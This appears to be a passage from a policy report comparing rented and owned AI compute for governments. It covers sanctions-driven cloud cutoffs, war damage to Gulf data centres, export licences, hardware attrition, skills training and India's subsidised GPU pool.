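On 18 July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds 49 percent. Microsoft then cut off Nayara's access to services including Outlook email and Teams. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, just before the hearing.

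Reports disagree about how long the cutoff lasted. Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025), a news agency report, says it began on Monday 28 July, two days before services returned. The Star's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner Nayara takes Microsoft to court over outage* (2025) cites unnamed sources who say it began on Tuesday 22 July, in which case it would have lasted eight days. The longer period is more plausible, because by 28 July Nayara had already prepared a lawsuit and the court had issued a notice.

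Nayara complained that Microsoft was denying it access to its own data and to software it had paid for. It got temporary email from the Indian company Rediff, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*, but the new accounts could not restore its old files. After Microsoft restored access, Nayara said its data was intact and its business had not suffered. The refinery cut output that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

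Nayara argued that neither US nor Indian law required Microsoft to stop service. An Indian company had lost an American service because of a European decision, so customers need to consider every government with power over their provider. Nayara's contract was with Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, which made it easier to go to an Indian court. The court closed the case without deciding whether Microsoft had been entitled to stop service.

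The second dispute concerns Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. JusticeInfo, a news site on international justice, dates the US sanctions against him to an executive order of 6 February 2025. In May, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025) reported, citing ICC staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

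Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. It also mentioned a process "that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official". Both sides agree that Khan lost access, but it is unclear whether Microsoft or the court disconnected him. The ICC declined to comment, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. The same article cites a report that Microsoft's lawyers now think customers must decide for themselves which employees get access. If so, the next sanctioned organisation may have to disconnect its own staff or risk breaking US law.

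The ICC could have lost access to its evidence as well as its email. Opinio Juris' *Artificial Sanctions* (2025) describes the court's five-year, $2.5 million contract for RelativityOne, an American cloud system for reviewing evidence, and quotes court staff as saying that they keep essentially all their evidence in the cloud. The court has since decided to replace Microsoft's office software. Its top administrator, registrar Osvaldo Zavala Giler, accepted that the change would be "expensive, inefficient and inconvenient in the short term", according to Brussels Signal (2025). The court remains at risk, as UN experts (2026) reported that the United States had sanctioned its president and one of its trial lawyers on 18 August 2026.

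### When providers leave or enforce their terms

American cloud companies withdrew from Russia in stages after the invasion of Ukraine. Oracle suspended its operations there on 2 March 2022. Within about a week, Microsoft had suspended new sales, and Amazon and Google had stopped accepting new cloud customers from Russia. Many existing customers kept their service for much longer. In December 2023 the EU banned the supply of business management software to Russian companies, and Microsoft began to close the affected cloud products the following March. Russian companies that started moving off these services in 2022 therefore had up to two years to finish, although they could not have known that at the time.

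Nvidia stopped shipping to Russia in March 2022 and closed its business there in October. Yandex and Sberbank, which had already bought large clusters of Nvidia chips, trained and released their own language models in 2023. This is the best evidence that owned chips can stay useful after a supplier leaves. But conditions were favourable, because both companies had skilled engineers and Russian buyers could get some parts through other countries.

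A provider can also cut off access when no sanctions require it. On 25 September 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by Israel's defence ministry. It was reviewing a report in The Guardian that an Israeli intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians, and had found evidence supporting parts of it. Microsoft said it had reviewed only its own business records, not the customer's content.

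The unit appears to have moved its data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre before the cutoff, within days of The Guardian's article in August, and it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A second American provider can therefore protect a customer from one company's terms, but it would not have helped if the US government had ordered the cutoff.

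### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

At the start of March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran was retaliating for the US-Israeli campaign against it. The attacks damaged buildings and cut power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, separate data centres that can take over from one another. The Emirati region has three, and the strikes impaired two of them at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the usual backup plans failed because they assume that only one zone will fail. It adds that customers are responsible for keeping their own copies outside the region.

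Amazon's first messages gave little indication of how serious the outage would be. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), an outage tracker's record, shows Amazon describing a "localized power issue" in Bahrain on 2 March and expecting repairs to take at least a day. Late that evening it advised customers to consider copying their data out of the region if they could, and two hours later it disclosed the drone strikes. The tracker marks the incident as resolved after 50 days, but the service had not been restored.

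Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reported a second disruption in late March. In April another Bahraini zone failed and took the whole region offline. Tanna reported for Reuters that month that neither region could support customers' applications and that Amazon had stopped billing there. On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

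Most customers had restored their services in other regions by then, using backups or data they could still reach. Customers in Bahrain had several weeks between the first strike and the loss of the whole region, so those who copied their data promptly avoided losing it. Amazon suggested moving to the United States, Europe or Asia Pacific, depending on where customers could legally keep their data. A bank that had to keep its only copy in Bahrain would have had nowhere to send it without an exemption.

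American ownership may have made these sites targets. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. Domestic ownership might make a data centre less attractive to enemies of the United States, but not to the host country's own enemies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also report Iranian threats against Stargate UAE, a data centre that the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI, so local ownership offers little protection if the main user is American.

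These cases are weaker evidence about access to AI chips than about access to office software and ordinary cloud services. Nayara and Khan lost email and related tools. Most of the Russian withdrawals involved business software and general cloud accounts. The Israeli case involved AI services, but Microsoft did not say how much computing power it cut off. IsDown (2026), another outage tracker, listed Amazon's machine-learning service, SageMaker, among those affected in the Emirates, but there is no public count of the AI chips Amazon lost.

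AI work could be easier to move than email, because a trained open-weight model is a large file that can run on any suitable machine, while an email system has years of messages and thousands of users. It could also be harder, because the new provider needs to have free AI chips. Amazon's other regions could take on banks and delivery apps, but they might not have had room for a customer that suddenly needed 1,000 H100s.

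### The same events with owned chips

If the EU had sanctioned a company that ran its own cluster, Microsoft could not have switched that cluster off. The company might still have lost its maintenance contract, its network equipment supplier and its bank. If it had kept the chips in an American colocation hall, it could have lost access to the building too.

Export rules can also change with little warning. BIS filed the November 2026 rule for public inspection on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster mentions a conditional 30-day exception for some shipments already on their way. A buyer who had paid for chips that hadn't yet shipped could have had to wait for a licence.

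Owners have no advantage in a fire or an ordinary breakdown. In September 2025 a battery fire in a data centre owned by the South Korean government took more than 600 public systems offline and destroyed 858 terabytes of officials' files that had no outside backup. Amazon's cloud also failed for most of a day in October 2025, but a hyperscaler can usually send hundreds of engineers to fix the problem.

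If a military strike destroyed an owned cluster, its owner would lose the chips as well as the service. Many commercial insurance policies exclude war damage, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. If that is a yearly price, insuring 1,000 chips at $50,000 each would cost $2.5 million a year, adding 12 percent to the $21 million annual cost of owning them in the earlier example. A renter can leave the risk of losing the chips to the cloud company, which will presumably recover some of the cost through its prices.

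### Licence conditions and location checks

A US export licence covers a particular buyer and use, and can carry conditions that last as long as the chips do. In countries where chips need a licence, they need another one when they change hands, which can hinder an emergency transfer. If fire destroyed a Thai hospital's cluster and a nearby university wanted to give the hospital 40 H100s, the university would probably need a licence to transfer them. It could more easily give the hospital an account on its own machines, unless its licence restricts who may use them.

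The same problem arises if a domestic cloud company goes bankrupt, because whoever takes over its chips may need a licence. US rules also forbid companies from servicing equipment they know was exported or transferred illegally. A previous owner's violation could therefore prevent a buyer of second-hand chips from getting them repaired, so buyers should ask for the paperwork.

Location checks would let the US government or a supplier confirm where a chip is. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out China. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy.

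The Chip Security Act, still before Congress, would require a location check. The November 2026 rule does not appear to include one, since Morrison Foerster's summary of its changes mentions none. Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it had built location software that customers can choose to install. The company opposes any built-in "kill switch" that would let someone disable a chip remotely.

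Reporting a chip's location doesn't switch the chip off, but a later software update could make the chip stop working if a check fails. The owner of a domestic cluster would then be about as exposed to a cutoff as a cloud customer. Before buying, a government should ask what a chip does when it can't reach the checking server, because a cluster that has to contact a foreign server every week to keep working offers little protection against a cutoff.

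### How fast would an owned cluster shrink?

An owner without spare parts loses capacity gradually. In its 2024 report on training the Llama 3 model, Meta counted 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from faulty GPU memory over 54 days on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, about 9 percent of the chips would have a fault in a year. Many of those chips probably worked again after a reset or repair, so 9 percent is a pessimistic figure for permanent losses. The table also uses a milder assumption of 3 percent.

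| Years without new chips or parts | Chips left if 3% fail a year | Chips left if 9% fail a year | Computing power compared with a new cluster at the same price, if 9% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 91% | 64% |
| 2 | 94% | 83% | 41% |
| 4 | 89% | 69% | 17% |
| 6 | 83% | 57% | 7% |

The last column is based on the assumption that the computing power a given sum can buy doubles every two years. This column matters to a company competing with foreign AI developers, but a hospital that keeps using the same model to summarize notes can ignore it as long as enough chips still work.

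Real losses would be less smooth, because a failed network switch can stop many healthy chips, and one bad chip can hold up a job that needs all eight in its server. Engineers can offset some of this by combining working parts from broken machines. Without software updates, known security holes stay open and new models may not run. Even free updates can be cut off, as when Intel temporarily blocked driver downloads in Russia in late 2022.

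Over four years, an owner losing 9 percent of its chips a year would miss out on as much computing as a renter whose service stopped for eight months. At 3 percent, the equivalent is under three months. A renter who can find another cloud within a few weeks therefore loses less computing in total than an owner who can't get parts. But the renter has no computing at all during the outage, which is far worse for an ambulance service than for a research project.

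Spare chips can delay the decline. At the higher rate of about 9 percent a year, a cluster of 1,000 chips would need about 90 replacements annually. If each costs $40,000 with its share of a server, a stock of 100 would cost $4 million and last about 13 months. At 3 percent a year, it would last more than three years. The owner has to buy these spares before the cutoff, and they become outdated in storage.

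### How likely is a cutoff?

We can't estimate the probability of being cut off from the cases above, because they are only the ones that made the news and nobody publishes how many customers cloud companies cut off for political reasons. Each customer also had a particular reason to be at risk, such as a sanctioned shareholder, an official in conflict with Washington or a location in a region at war. A Kenyan university with none of these is much less exposed than the ICC.

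Cloud companies have a strong commercial reason to keep serving people, because every cutoff gives other customers a reason to leave. The ICC is leaving, and Brussels Signal reports that the German army signed a seven-year contract for an open-source alternative to Microsoft's office software in April 2025, before the dispute over Khan's email became public. Microsoft quickly restored service to Nayara, and its lawyers looked for a way to avoid closing accounts. Both actions are consistent with this incentive.

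But the company may not get to choose, because if the US government bans a service, a provider that continues it risks penalties in its largest market. The companies that left Russia gave up revenue. The US government also imposed new sanctions on the ICC in August 2026, more than a year after the first ones had set off a European campaign against dependence on American software. Protecting American cloud sales was evidently not its priority. Companies also have less incentive to keep serving small customers, since they lose little revenue by leaving a poor country.

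The damage from losing access depends on which service stops. Suppose an agency faces a 1 percent chance each year of losing an AI service for 60 days. If each day without it costs the public $50,000, the expected loss is $30,000 a year. If the service directs ambulances and each day without it costs $500,000, the expected loss is $300,000 a year. An agency could reasonably spend ten times as much protecting the second service, even though both have the same provider and the same risk of being cut off.

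Sanctions that end cloud services will often stop chip sales at the same time. A government that waits until after a cutoff to build a cluster may be unable to buy the chips. This is the best security argument for owning some chips in advance, and it applies mainly to work that a country can't do without.

### Protections and their costs

The agency in the earlier switching example stores 200 terabytes of satellite images and runs a 70-billion-parameter model on 20 rented H100s. At $2.95 an hour each, renting them costs about $517,000 a year. The costs below are rough estimates for this agency.

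| Protection | Yearly cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the data with a second cloud provider | $48,000, at 2 cents per gigabyte per month | The provider may have no free chips when the agency needs them |
| Copy of the data and model at home | $10,000, if storage equipment costs $50,000 and lasts five years | The agency still needs somewhere to run the model |
| Open-weight model, ready to use | Mostly staff time for testing | It may be weaker than a closed model |
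| Reserve server with eight H100s | $168,000 | It can't handle the normal workload |

The agency should start by keeping two copies, which would add about 11 percent to its chip bill and would have prevented most of the permanent losses in the Gulf. At least one should be outside the region, and the agency should hold the encryption keys itself. Staff should also regularly test that they can restore the copies, because they may otherwise discover during an emergency that they can't.

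The choice of second provider depends on the risk. Another American cloud would help with a technical fault or a dispute over terms, but US sanctions could cut off both American providers at once. A domestic or European provider offers more protection from US government action, though it may also use American chips and software. Keeping chips reserved with a second provider costs far more than storing a copy there, so most agencies would have to accept some delay when switching.

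A customer that reaches a closed model only over the internet cannot copy it, so if the provider closes the account, the customer loses the model and any adaptations made to it. An agency can reduce this risk by keeping an open-weight model at home, even if it uses a closed one every day. It should test its prompts and software on both, since a prompt that works well on one model may fail on the other.

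A reserve server makes sense only for essential work. Eight H100s could run two copies of the agency's model, which might be enough for emergency calls and flood warnings but not for every clerk's routine questions. The government has to decide beforehand who gets access, or each ministry will say its work is essential.

The reserve server should be in a different building from the main system, with its own power supply and staff who know how to start it. In Thailand, Malaysia and the other three countries named in the November 2026 rule, a government would need a US licence even for this one server, so it should apply long before it expects trouble. A contract can also help by requiring the cloud company to give notice before closing an account and to let the customer download its data afterwards. Sanctions may prevent the company from honouring these terms, but the terms would be useful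 in a commercial dispute or if the company left the market.

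## Does owning a cluster train more local engineers?

Owning a cluster gives local engineers a chance to learn how to run one, which renting mostly doesn't. But some owners leave their machines idle or closed to students, and most people who work with AI need other skills. The evidence is partial, because no published study appears to have tracked engineers in similar countries where some owned clusters and others rented.

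### Four sets of skills

- **Running the building:** power, cooling, fire protection and physical security.
- **Running the cluster:** keeping the network working, scheduling jobs, replacing faulty parts and updating software.
- **Training and adapting models:** splitting a model and its data across many chips, and finding out why a run is slow or has crashed.
- **Building applications:** putting a finished model into a product, such as an app that identifies crop diseases.

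The table shows which of these local staff can practise under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Building | Cluster | Training models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign cloud region | No | Software only | Yes, within budget | Yes |
| Hyperscaler's region in the country | A few jobs | Software only, for customers | Yes, if the region has suitable chips | Yes |
| Domestic cloud company | Yes, if it runs its own building | Yes | Yes | Yes |
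| Own cluster in rented space | Only the landlord's staff | Yes | Yes, up to the cluster's size | Yes |
| State cluster | Yes, unless a contractor does it | Yes, unless a contractor does it | Yes, up to the cluster's size | Yes |

"Software only" means that a customer who rents whole servers can install a scheduler, create user accounts and manage a queue, much as an owner would, but the cloud company's staff still replace failed chips and cables. Anyone with a laptop and an internet connection can learn to build applications, so owning a cluster makes little difference to that skill.

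### Learning by running machines

Owning a cluster could train more local engineers because people learn to operate one by doing it. An engineer can read about faulty network links, but finding a bad link among hundreds of working ones while users wait takes practice.

Aykut and colleagues report that engineers who can manage GPU clusters are often scarce in emerging markets. Physics researchers surveyed for *Status of the Computing for Research in Africa* (2022) complained of a lack of professionals to install and run data centres.

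The best example of ownership training local engineers comes from South Africa, where the Centre for High Performance Computing gives retired research computers to African universities. CSIR's *Retired supercomputers power Africa's problem-solver pipeline*, an article by the centre's parent organisation, reports that the project placed 35 small systems in 11 countries in its first decade and held more than 30 workshops for over 700 people. Students at the University of the Witwatersrand set up their own machines, use them to teach undergraduates and compete internationally.

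The project averaged about 20 workshop participants per system, at a low price because the hardware was second-hand. But the figures come from the organisation that runs the project, and they count attendance rather than later jobs. They show that people can learn to run a cluster on old machines, but not that a country needs to buy new ones.

*An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (Roth and Posner, 2026) covers 102 universities and colleges, based on their course catalogues and websites. Of these, 63 had their own clusters, but only 20 of the 87 clusters were documented as open to teaching. Fourteen of the 63 owners listed no course in high-performance computing.

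The study's totals imply that 78 percent of institutions that owned a cluster offered at least one course in the subject, compared with 51 percent of those without one. Ownership may not explain the gap, because most owners were full universities, which tend to be larger and better funded than the applied-science colleges in the sample.

Access seems to matter more than ownership. Only 11 percent of the 178 courses mentioned using a cluster, and 7 percent covered job scheduling. Where teaching access was restricted, courses put less emphasis on practical skills. Users had to apply through a research project for access to 49 of the clusters, which is a high barrier for a student who wants to try something for an afternoon. The study relied on published documents, so it may have missed informal access, and it excluded courses that simply used a cluster for machine learning. It is still the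 strongest evidence here because it covers owners that teach nothing as well as the successful ones.

### Learning on current chips

Supporters of renting argue that engineers gain more from early access to new hardware than from maintaining old machines. Senegal's national supercomputer shows that an owned machine can take years to come into use. The government signed a €15 million financing agreement for it in December 2016, and in January 2019 the minister expected delivery within months, according to Ecofin Agency's *Atos to deliver Senegal's supercomputer in the coming months* (2019). In August 2023, UCAD's *Revue de presse du 21 au 25 août 2023* (2023), a university press review, reported that tests had begun a few weeks earlier.

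The machine has 48 Nvidia V100 chips, a 2017 design. By the time of those tests, Nvidia had released two newer generations of data-centre chips. A Senegalese researcher with a modest budget could have rented V100s from abroad during most of the wait.

Old chips also limit what people can learn. *Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2025) explains that flash attention, a widely used way of speeding up language models, depends on features that older chips lack. Côte d'Ivoire's national machine has 24 K80 chips, from a 2012 generation. Operators can practise scheduling and repairs on them, but users can't practise some current methods of training models.

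However, most people who rent don't get new hardware either. Manouan and colleagues cite a United Nations analysis of about 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, an African competition platform, in which only 5 percent had the computing power their projects needed. The rest relied on Google's Colab service, which offers a few free hours a week on older chips and charges for better ones. Many Africans can't easily pay for an upgrade because cloud providers usually require an international bank card. Credit card ownership averaged about 4 percent in sub-Saharan Africa in 2021, and few providers accept the mobile money commonly used there.

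Money is a barrier in richer universities too. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed academic AI researchers about their computing power. The typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 percent had no cloud budget, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). Only 24 percent had servers joined by InfiniBand, a fast network common in large AI clusters, so the others had little chance to practise training models across many machines at full speed. They could practise on rented clusters only if somebody paid for it.

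### InstaDeep

InstaDeep, an AI company founded in Tunisia, is the success story usually cited for owning compute. It started in 2014 with two computers and $2,000, and the German company BioNTech bought it in 2023 for about $700 million, according to The Star's *InstaDeep CEO takes AI from Tunis to London* (2024). InstaDeep had bought an Nvidia DGX, a server full of AI chips, in 2018. Tsado and Miller, in *Africa's AI moment*, credit that purchase with "catalyzing its growth".

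InstaDeep clearly learned to run such machines. InstaDeep (2021) announced that Nvidia had promoted it to top-level service partner in April 2021, a status that required proven expertise in deploying GPU supercomputers. After the sale, it launched Kyber, a cluster with ten times its previous computing power. Launch Base Africa's *InstaDeep's Compute Power Surges 10x with Launch of New Supercomputer* (2024) ranks Kyber among the world's 100 most powerful AI clusters.

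It is much harder to show that the 2018 purchase caused InstaDeep's growth. Growing companies buy equipment, so the growth may have led to the purchase. Research that InstaDeep presented at a machine-learning conference in 2018 also attracted offers to work with Google and DeepMind. The company had moved its headquarters to London in 2016 because Tunisian rules made it hard to raise money, according to Today Africa. It was therefore no longer a domestic owner in the usual sense when it bought the server.

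We also know about InstaDeep because it succeeded. Nobody seems to have counted the African start-ups that bought a similar server and closed, or those that grew just as fast on rented chips. Tsado and Miller, who promote investment in African computing, add that a Tunisian incubator shared a similar system among eight start-ups, which then attracted new capital. But the incubator may have picked the eight most promising. When a shared machine has too many applicants, a better test would be to admit them by lottery, then compare the winners with the losers two years later.

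### How many jobs does a data centre bring?

A data centre employs few people once it is running. The Lowdown Blog's *Data Centers Provide Few Jobs Post Build; Mostly Janitorial, Security* (2025) reposts an investigation by the news site Rest of World into 17 projects in Chile. The projects would create at most 1,547 operating jobs in total, or about 90 each, mostly in security and cleaning. Chile's president had said that Microsoft's data centres alone would generate more than 81,000 jobs across the economy.

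A Brazilian estimate is far higher, at 1,860 permanent positions for a 100-megawatt AI data centre. *Data Centers* (2026) takes it from a consultancy study that the data-centre company Scala helped to commission. The study modelled how spending spreads through the economy, so the figure is a projection, not a count of actual jobs. *Data Centers* also argues that a site deserves credit for the jobs its computing makes possible elsewhere. That is fair for computing as a whole, but a software developer in São Paulo can often do the same job using chips in Virginia.

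The operator's business model also affects the number of jobs. Revelio Labs' *Not All Data Centers Are Created Equal* (2026) found that colocation firms in the United States employ more than ten times as many people per square foot as hyperscalers, whose engineers can work remotely. But a hyperscale campus can be 25 times larger, so it may still employ more people in total. Many of the extra colocation jobs are in sales and customer support, and an American colocation firm could create as many of those as a local one.

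Some local operators use their buildings for training. In South Africa, Digital Parks Africa lets trainees from the IBTC DC Academy work in its live data centre, according to ITWeb's *Master Power, Digital Parks back 2026 data centre talent pipeline* (2026). The academy follows this with internships and jobs at data-centre operators. The 2026 intake is too recent to have produced results, and the course covers the building more than the AI cluster inside it.

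### What do the cloud companies' training programmes deliver?

Hyperscalers often announce training along with their investments. Microsoft promised to train about 200,000 people in Malaysia and 840,000 in Indonesia. Its African programmes have published more results:

| Programme | Reached or engaged | Active or trained | Certified | Jobs reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, 2021 to 2024 | 4 million | 350,000 | 70,000 | None |
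| South Africa, since 2025 | 4 million | 1.4 million | Nearly 500,000 | None |
| 4Afrika, over eight years | Not given | 1.6 million | Not given | More than 2,000 |

The Nigerian figures come from TechCabal's *Microsoft trained 4 million Nigerians in tech skills in 3 years*, and the South African ones from Microsoft (2026). The 4 million Nigerians in TechCabal's headline are people who opened Microsoft's learning material. Fewer than one in ten took an active part, and fewer than one in 50 earned a certificate, but Microsoft also describes all 4 million as having received digital training.

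Only 4Afrika, an older programme, has a figure for jobs. Microsoft says the programme placed more than 2,000 graduates in jobs within three months, and another Microsoft document gives the number of people trained as 1.6 million. That is about one placement for every 800 people trained, although many of them were probably not looking for work. These are Microsoft's own figures, and they don't show how many people would have found jobs anyway.

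The programmes mostly teach people to use AI and build applications, little of which would prepare someone to run a cluster. Owning a cluster can teach a few people much more than these courses do. But the 70,000 certificates in Nigeria represent far more people than any cluster could employ, and the country had no data centre equipped for AI in September 2025.

### How the skills get lost

A badly planned cluster gives its staff little to learn from. The University of Warsaw installed three large systems in 2015. Two ran at full capacity for their first three years, but the third, built to analyse big data, never used more than about 20 percent of its computing power. *Attempt to Salvage Multi-million Dollars of Ill-conceived HPC System Investment* (Michalewicz, 2023) reports that the third system's outside connection was so slow that filling its disks would have taken two years, and that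 the technical staff would not take responsibility for the problem.

Michalewicz, who became the centre's director, wanted outside companies to rebuild the system as a cloud. He thought commercial providers were years ahead, and that his staff were too busy and had too little experience of serving ordinary users. Years of running supercomputers had not taught them to run a cloud service. This is one manager's side of a dispute. ChatGPT wrote his list of reasons the administrators resisted, though he says he would have given the same ones.

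His plan also shows how a contractor can end up with the expertise. The contractor's engineers work faster than local staff who are still learning, so a manager under pressure will keep relying on them. When the contract ends, the owner has a working system that none of its own staff fully understands.

Certificates can add to vendor lock-in whether a country rents or owns its compute, because many cover one company's tools. In Tunisia, nine instructors at ESPRIT University teach Nvidia's own courses, and the university has bought an Nvidia server, according to NVIDIA's *New AI Innovation Hub in Tunisia Drives Technological Advancement Across Africa*. Their students will be well prepared for most AI clusters, which use Nvidia chips, but less prepared for one built to avoid depending on Nvidia.

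Trained people also leave, and Manouan and colleagues name the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia as common destinations for skilled Africans. A cluster with four engineers loses a quarter of its operating staff when one emigrates, so an owner should train more people than the cluster needs. Departures disrupt a renter less, because the cloud company's staff keep the machines running.

### What to put in the contract

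A government can ask for training whether it buys a cluster or signs a large cloud contract. Tunisia made a similar arrangement without owning the chips. In November 2021, InstaDeep (2021) announced that it would reserve a server with eight Nvidia A100 chips for Tunisian users, in partnership with two ministries and the German development agency GIZ. InstaDeep's engineers would work on site in Tunis to train users and help them plan projects.

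The agreement covered access and teaching, but not how to run a cluster. Users could start a job from their code repository "without any software or technical knowledge needed", which is convenient for a start-up but doesn't teach anyone to manage a job queue. The announcement gives no date for the hub's own staff to take over. The South African project went further and paired every machine with training for the people who would run it.

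A fuller contract could include these terms:

- **Local operating staff.** Local employees fill a set share of the technical posts, including some with full administrator access. In a hyperscaler's region, the company could offer paid apprenticeships instead.
- **University access.** Students get a fixed number of chip-hours through a simple request, without needing a research project.
- **A handover schedule.** The contractor runs the cluster in the first year while local engineers watch and assist. They run it in the second year with the contractor on call. The contractor gets its last payment when they can shut the cluster down and restart it without help.
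- **Portable skills.** Courses use open-source tools such as Kubernetes alongside the supplier's own products.
- **Job results.** The supplier reports how many trainees finish and how many work in the field a year later.

Reserving one percent of a 1,000-chip cluster for universities would provide 87,600 chip-hours a year, enough to give 876 students 100 hours each. Renting the same time at November's H100 price of $2.95 an hour would cost about $258,000, or $295 per student. A country without a cluster could therefore teach hundreds of people to train models for a small fraction of the price of building one, and use a few second-hand machines to teach them how to run a cluster.

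## What have mixed arrangements delivered?

Most countries rent some AI compute from foreign clouds and own some at home. Many projects also mix the two, with uneven results so far. Indian companies have committed more than 38,000 chips to a national pool, but users were running only about a fifth of them in early 2026. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned a much bigger data centre in Kenya, but it did not proceed. Smaller projects in South Africa and Finland have produced working machines.

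| Project | Who pays | Who owns the chips | Who operates them | Who gets access | Announced | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's national pool | Users, with a 40% state subsidy | Private providers | The same providers | Approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies | 38,231 chips | About 7,400 in use, early 2026 |
| Olkaria, Kenya | G42 and partners, which wanted state guarantees | G42 and partners | Microsoft, for its cloud region | Cloud customers | 100 MW, growing to 1 GW | Nothing |
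| Cassava, South Africa | Cassava and its customers | Cassava | Cassava | Paying customers | 12,000 chips in five countries | About 3,000, mid-2026 |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | The Saudi sovereign wealth fund | Humain | Humain and American partners | Companies, including xAI | Several hundred thousand chips | US approval for up to 35,000, November 2025 |
| LUMI, Finland | The EU and 11 countries | A joint European body | A Finnish public company | Researchers and some companies | About 12,000 chips | All of them |

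### India's subsidized pool

India subsidises users who rent AI chips from private companies, and most of the chips are domestically owned. Firms such as Jio, Tata Communications and Yotta buy the chips, keep them in Indian data centres and bid an hourly price for each type. The lowest bid sets the rate. Users apply through a government portal, and the state covers 40 percent of their cost, according to a government reply in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament.

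India still relies on American clouds too. *Democratising AI in India* (2026), an official paper from the Press Information Bureau, describes the national compute pool alongside a $15 billion Google site in Visakhapatnam and an $8.3 billion Amazon investment in Maharashtra.

The same paper advertises chips at ₹65 an hour, or about 70 US cents at 90 rupees to the dollar. That is an average across strong and weak chips. The website veda.ng lists the lowest bids from May 2025, which give a better idea of what users pay for the chips suited to training:

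| Chip | Lowest bid per hour | User's share after the 40% subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all types, first round | ₹115 | ₹69 |
| Nvidia H100 | ₹153 | ₹92 |
| Nvidia B200 | ₹323 | ₹194 |

The minister gave parliament the same H100 figure of ₹92 in July 2025, as Lokmat Times (2025) reported. That is about a dollar, or roughly a third of the November 2026 market price.

A minister told parliament in March 2026 that the total was 38,231 chips, the latest official count, according to the news agency IANS (2026). Some press reports put it as high as 62,000 after a further expansion. Both totals cover chips that providers have agreed to supply, some of which may not be installed yet. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* reported that providers had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 approved by June 2025.

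Far fewer chips are in use. The Economic Times saw a letter to providers from IndiaAI, the agency that runs the scheme, and veda.ng relays the figures. Providers had committed 33,099 chips, the agency had assigned 12,638, and users were running 7,418, or 22 percent of those committed. Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) also reported in March that users were running a fifth of the chips. It attributed the low use to slow installation, slow allocation and users' lack of money.

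*Democratising Compute in India* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, gives a higher figure of 15,114 chips "in use". That is 38 percent of the roughly 40,000 chips it reports as available, the same share that the agency had assigned, according to the letter. The figure therefore probably counts all assigned chips, including idle ones.

Low use is a serious problem for the providers. An H100 rented at ₹140 an hour for 22 percent of the year would earn about $3,000, well below the $21,000 annual cost in the earlier ownership example. Even if rented all year, it would earn only $13,600. Some providers may have paid less for their hardware or borrowed more cheaply, but many must need other customers who pay more.

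### Who uses the Indian chips?

The scheme had just over 300 users in February 2026. Of the 190 projects it had approved by March, 78 belonged to government bodies, 76 to start-ups and other small firms, and 36 to academics and students. By August it had approved 237 projects, with 9.3 million chip-hours between them, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That is enough for each project to run eight chips for nearly seven months on average, but the total would keep the scheme's whole pool of chips busy for only ten days.

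The 9.3 million hours can't include the largest users. Sarvam, a start-up building Indian language models, received 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million chip-hours. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*, a page on the scheme's portal, puts the total subsidy allocated at ₹13.3 billion, or about $147 million. At the average bid price, the state's share of the cost for the 237 projects would be only about 3 percent of that. Nearly all the subsidy therefore seems to go to a few teams building large models.

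One of those teams, Sarvam, has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. The state is due to receive a 1 to 2 percent stake in the company, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. At the $1.5 billion valuation in that report, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million, more than the reported subsidy of about $11 million.

In March 2024 the cabinet approved ₹103.7 billion for the programme over five years, but the agency had received only ₹4 billion by February 2026. That is less than a third of the subsidy the agency has allocated, so it will need much more money as users incur charges.

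### Idle chips and long queues

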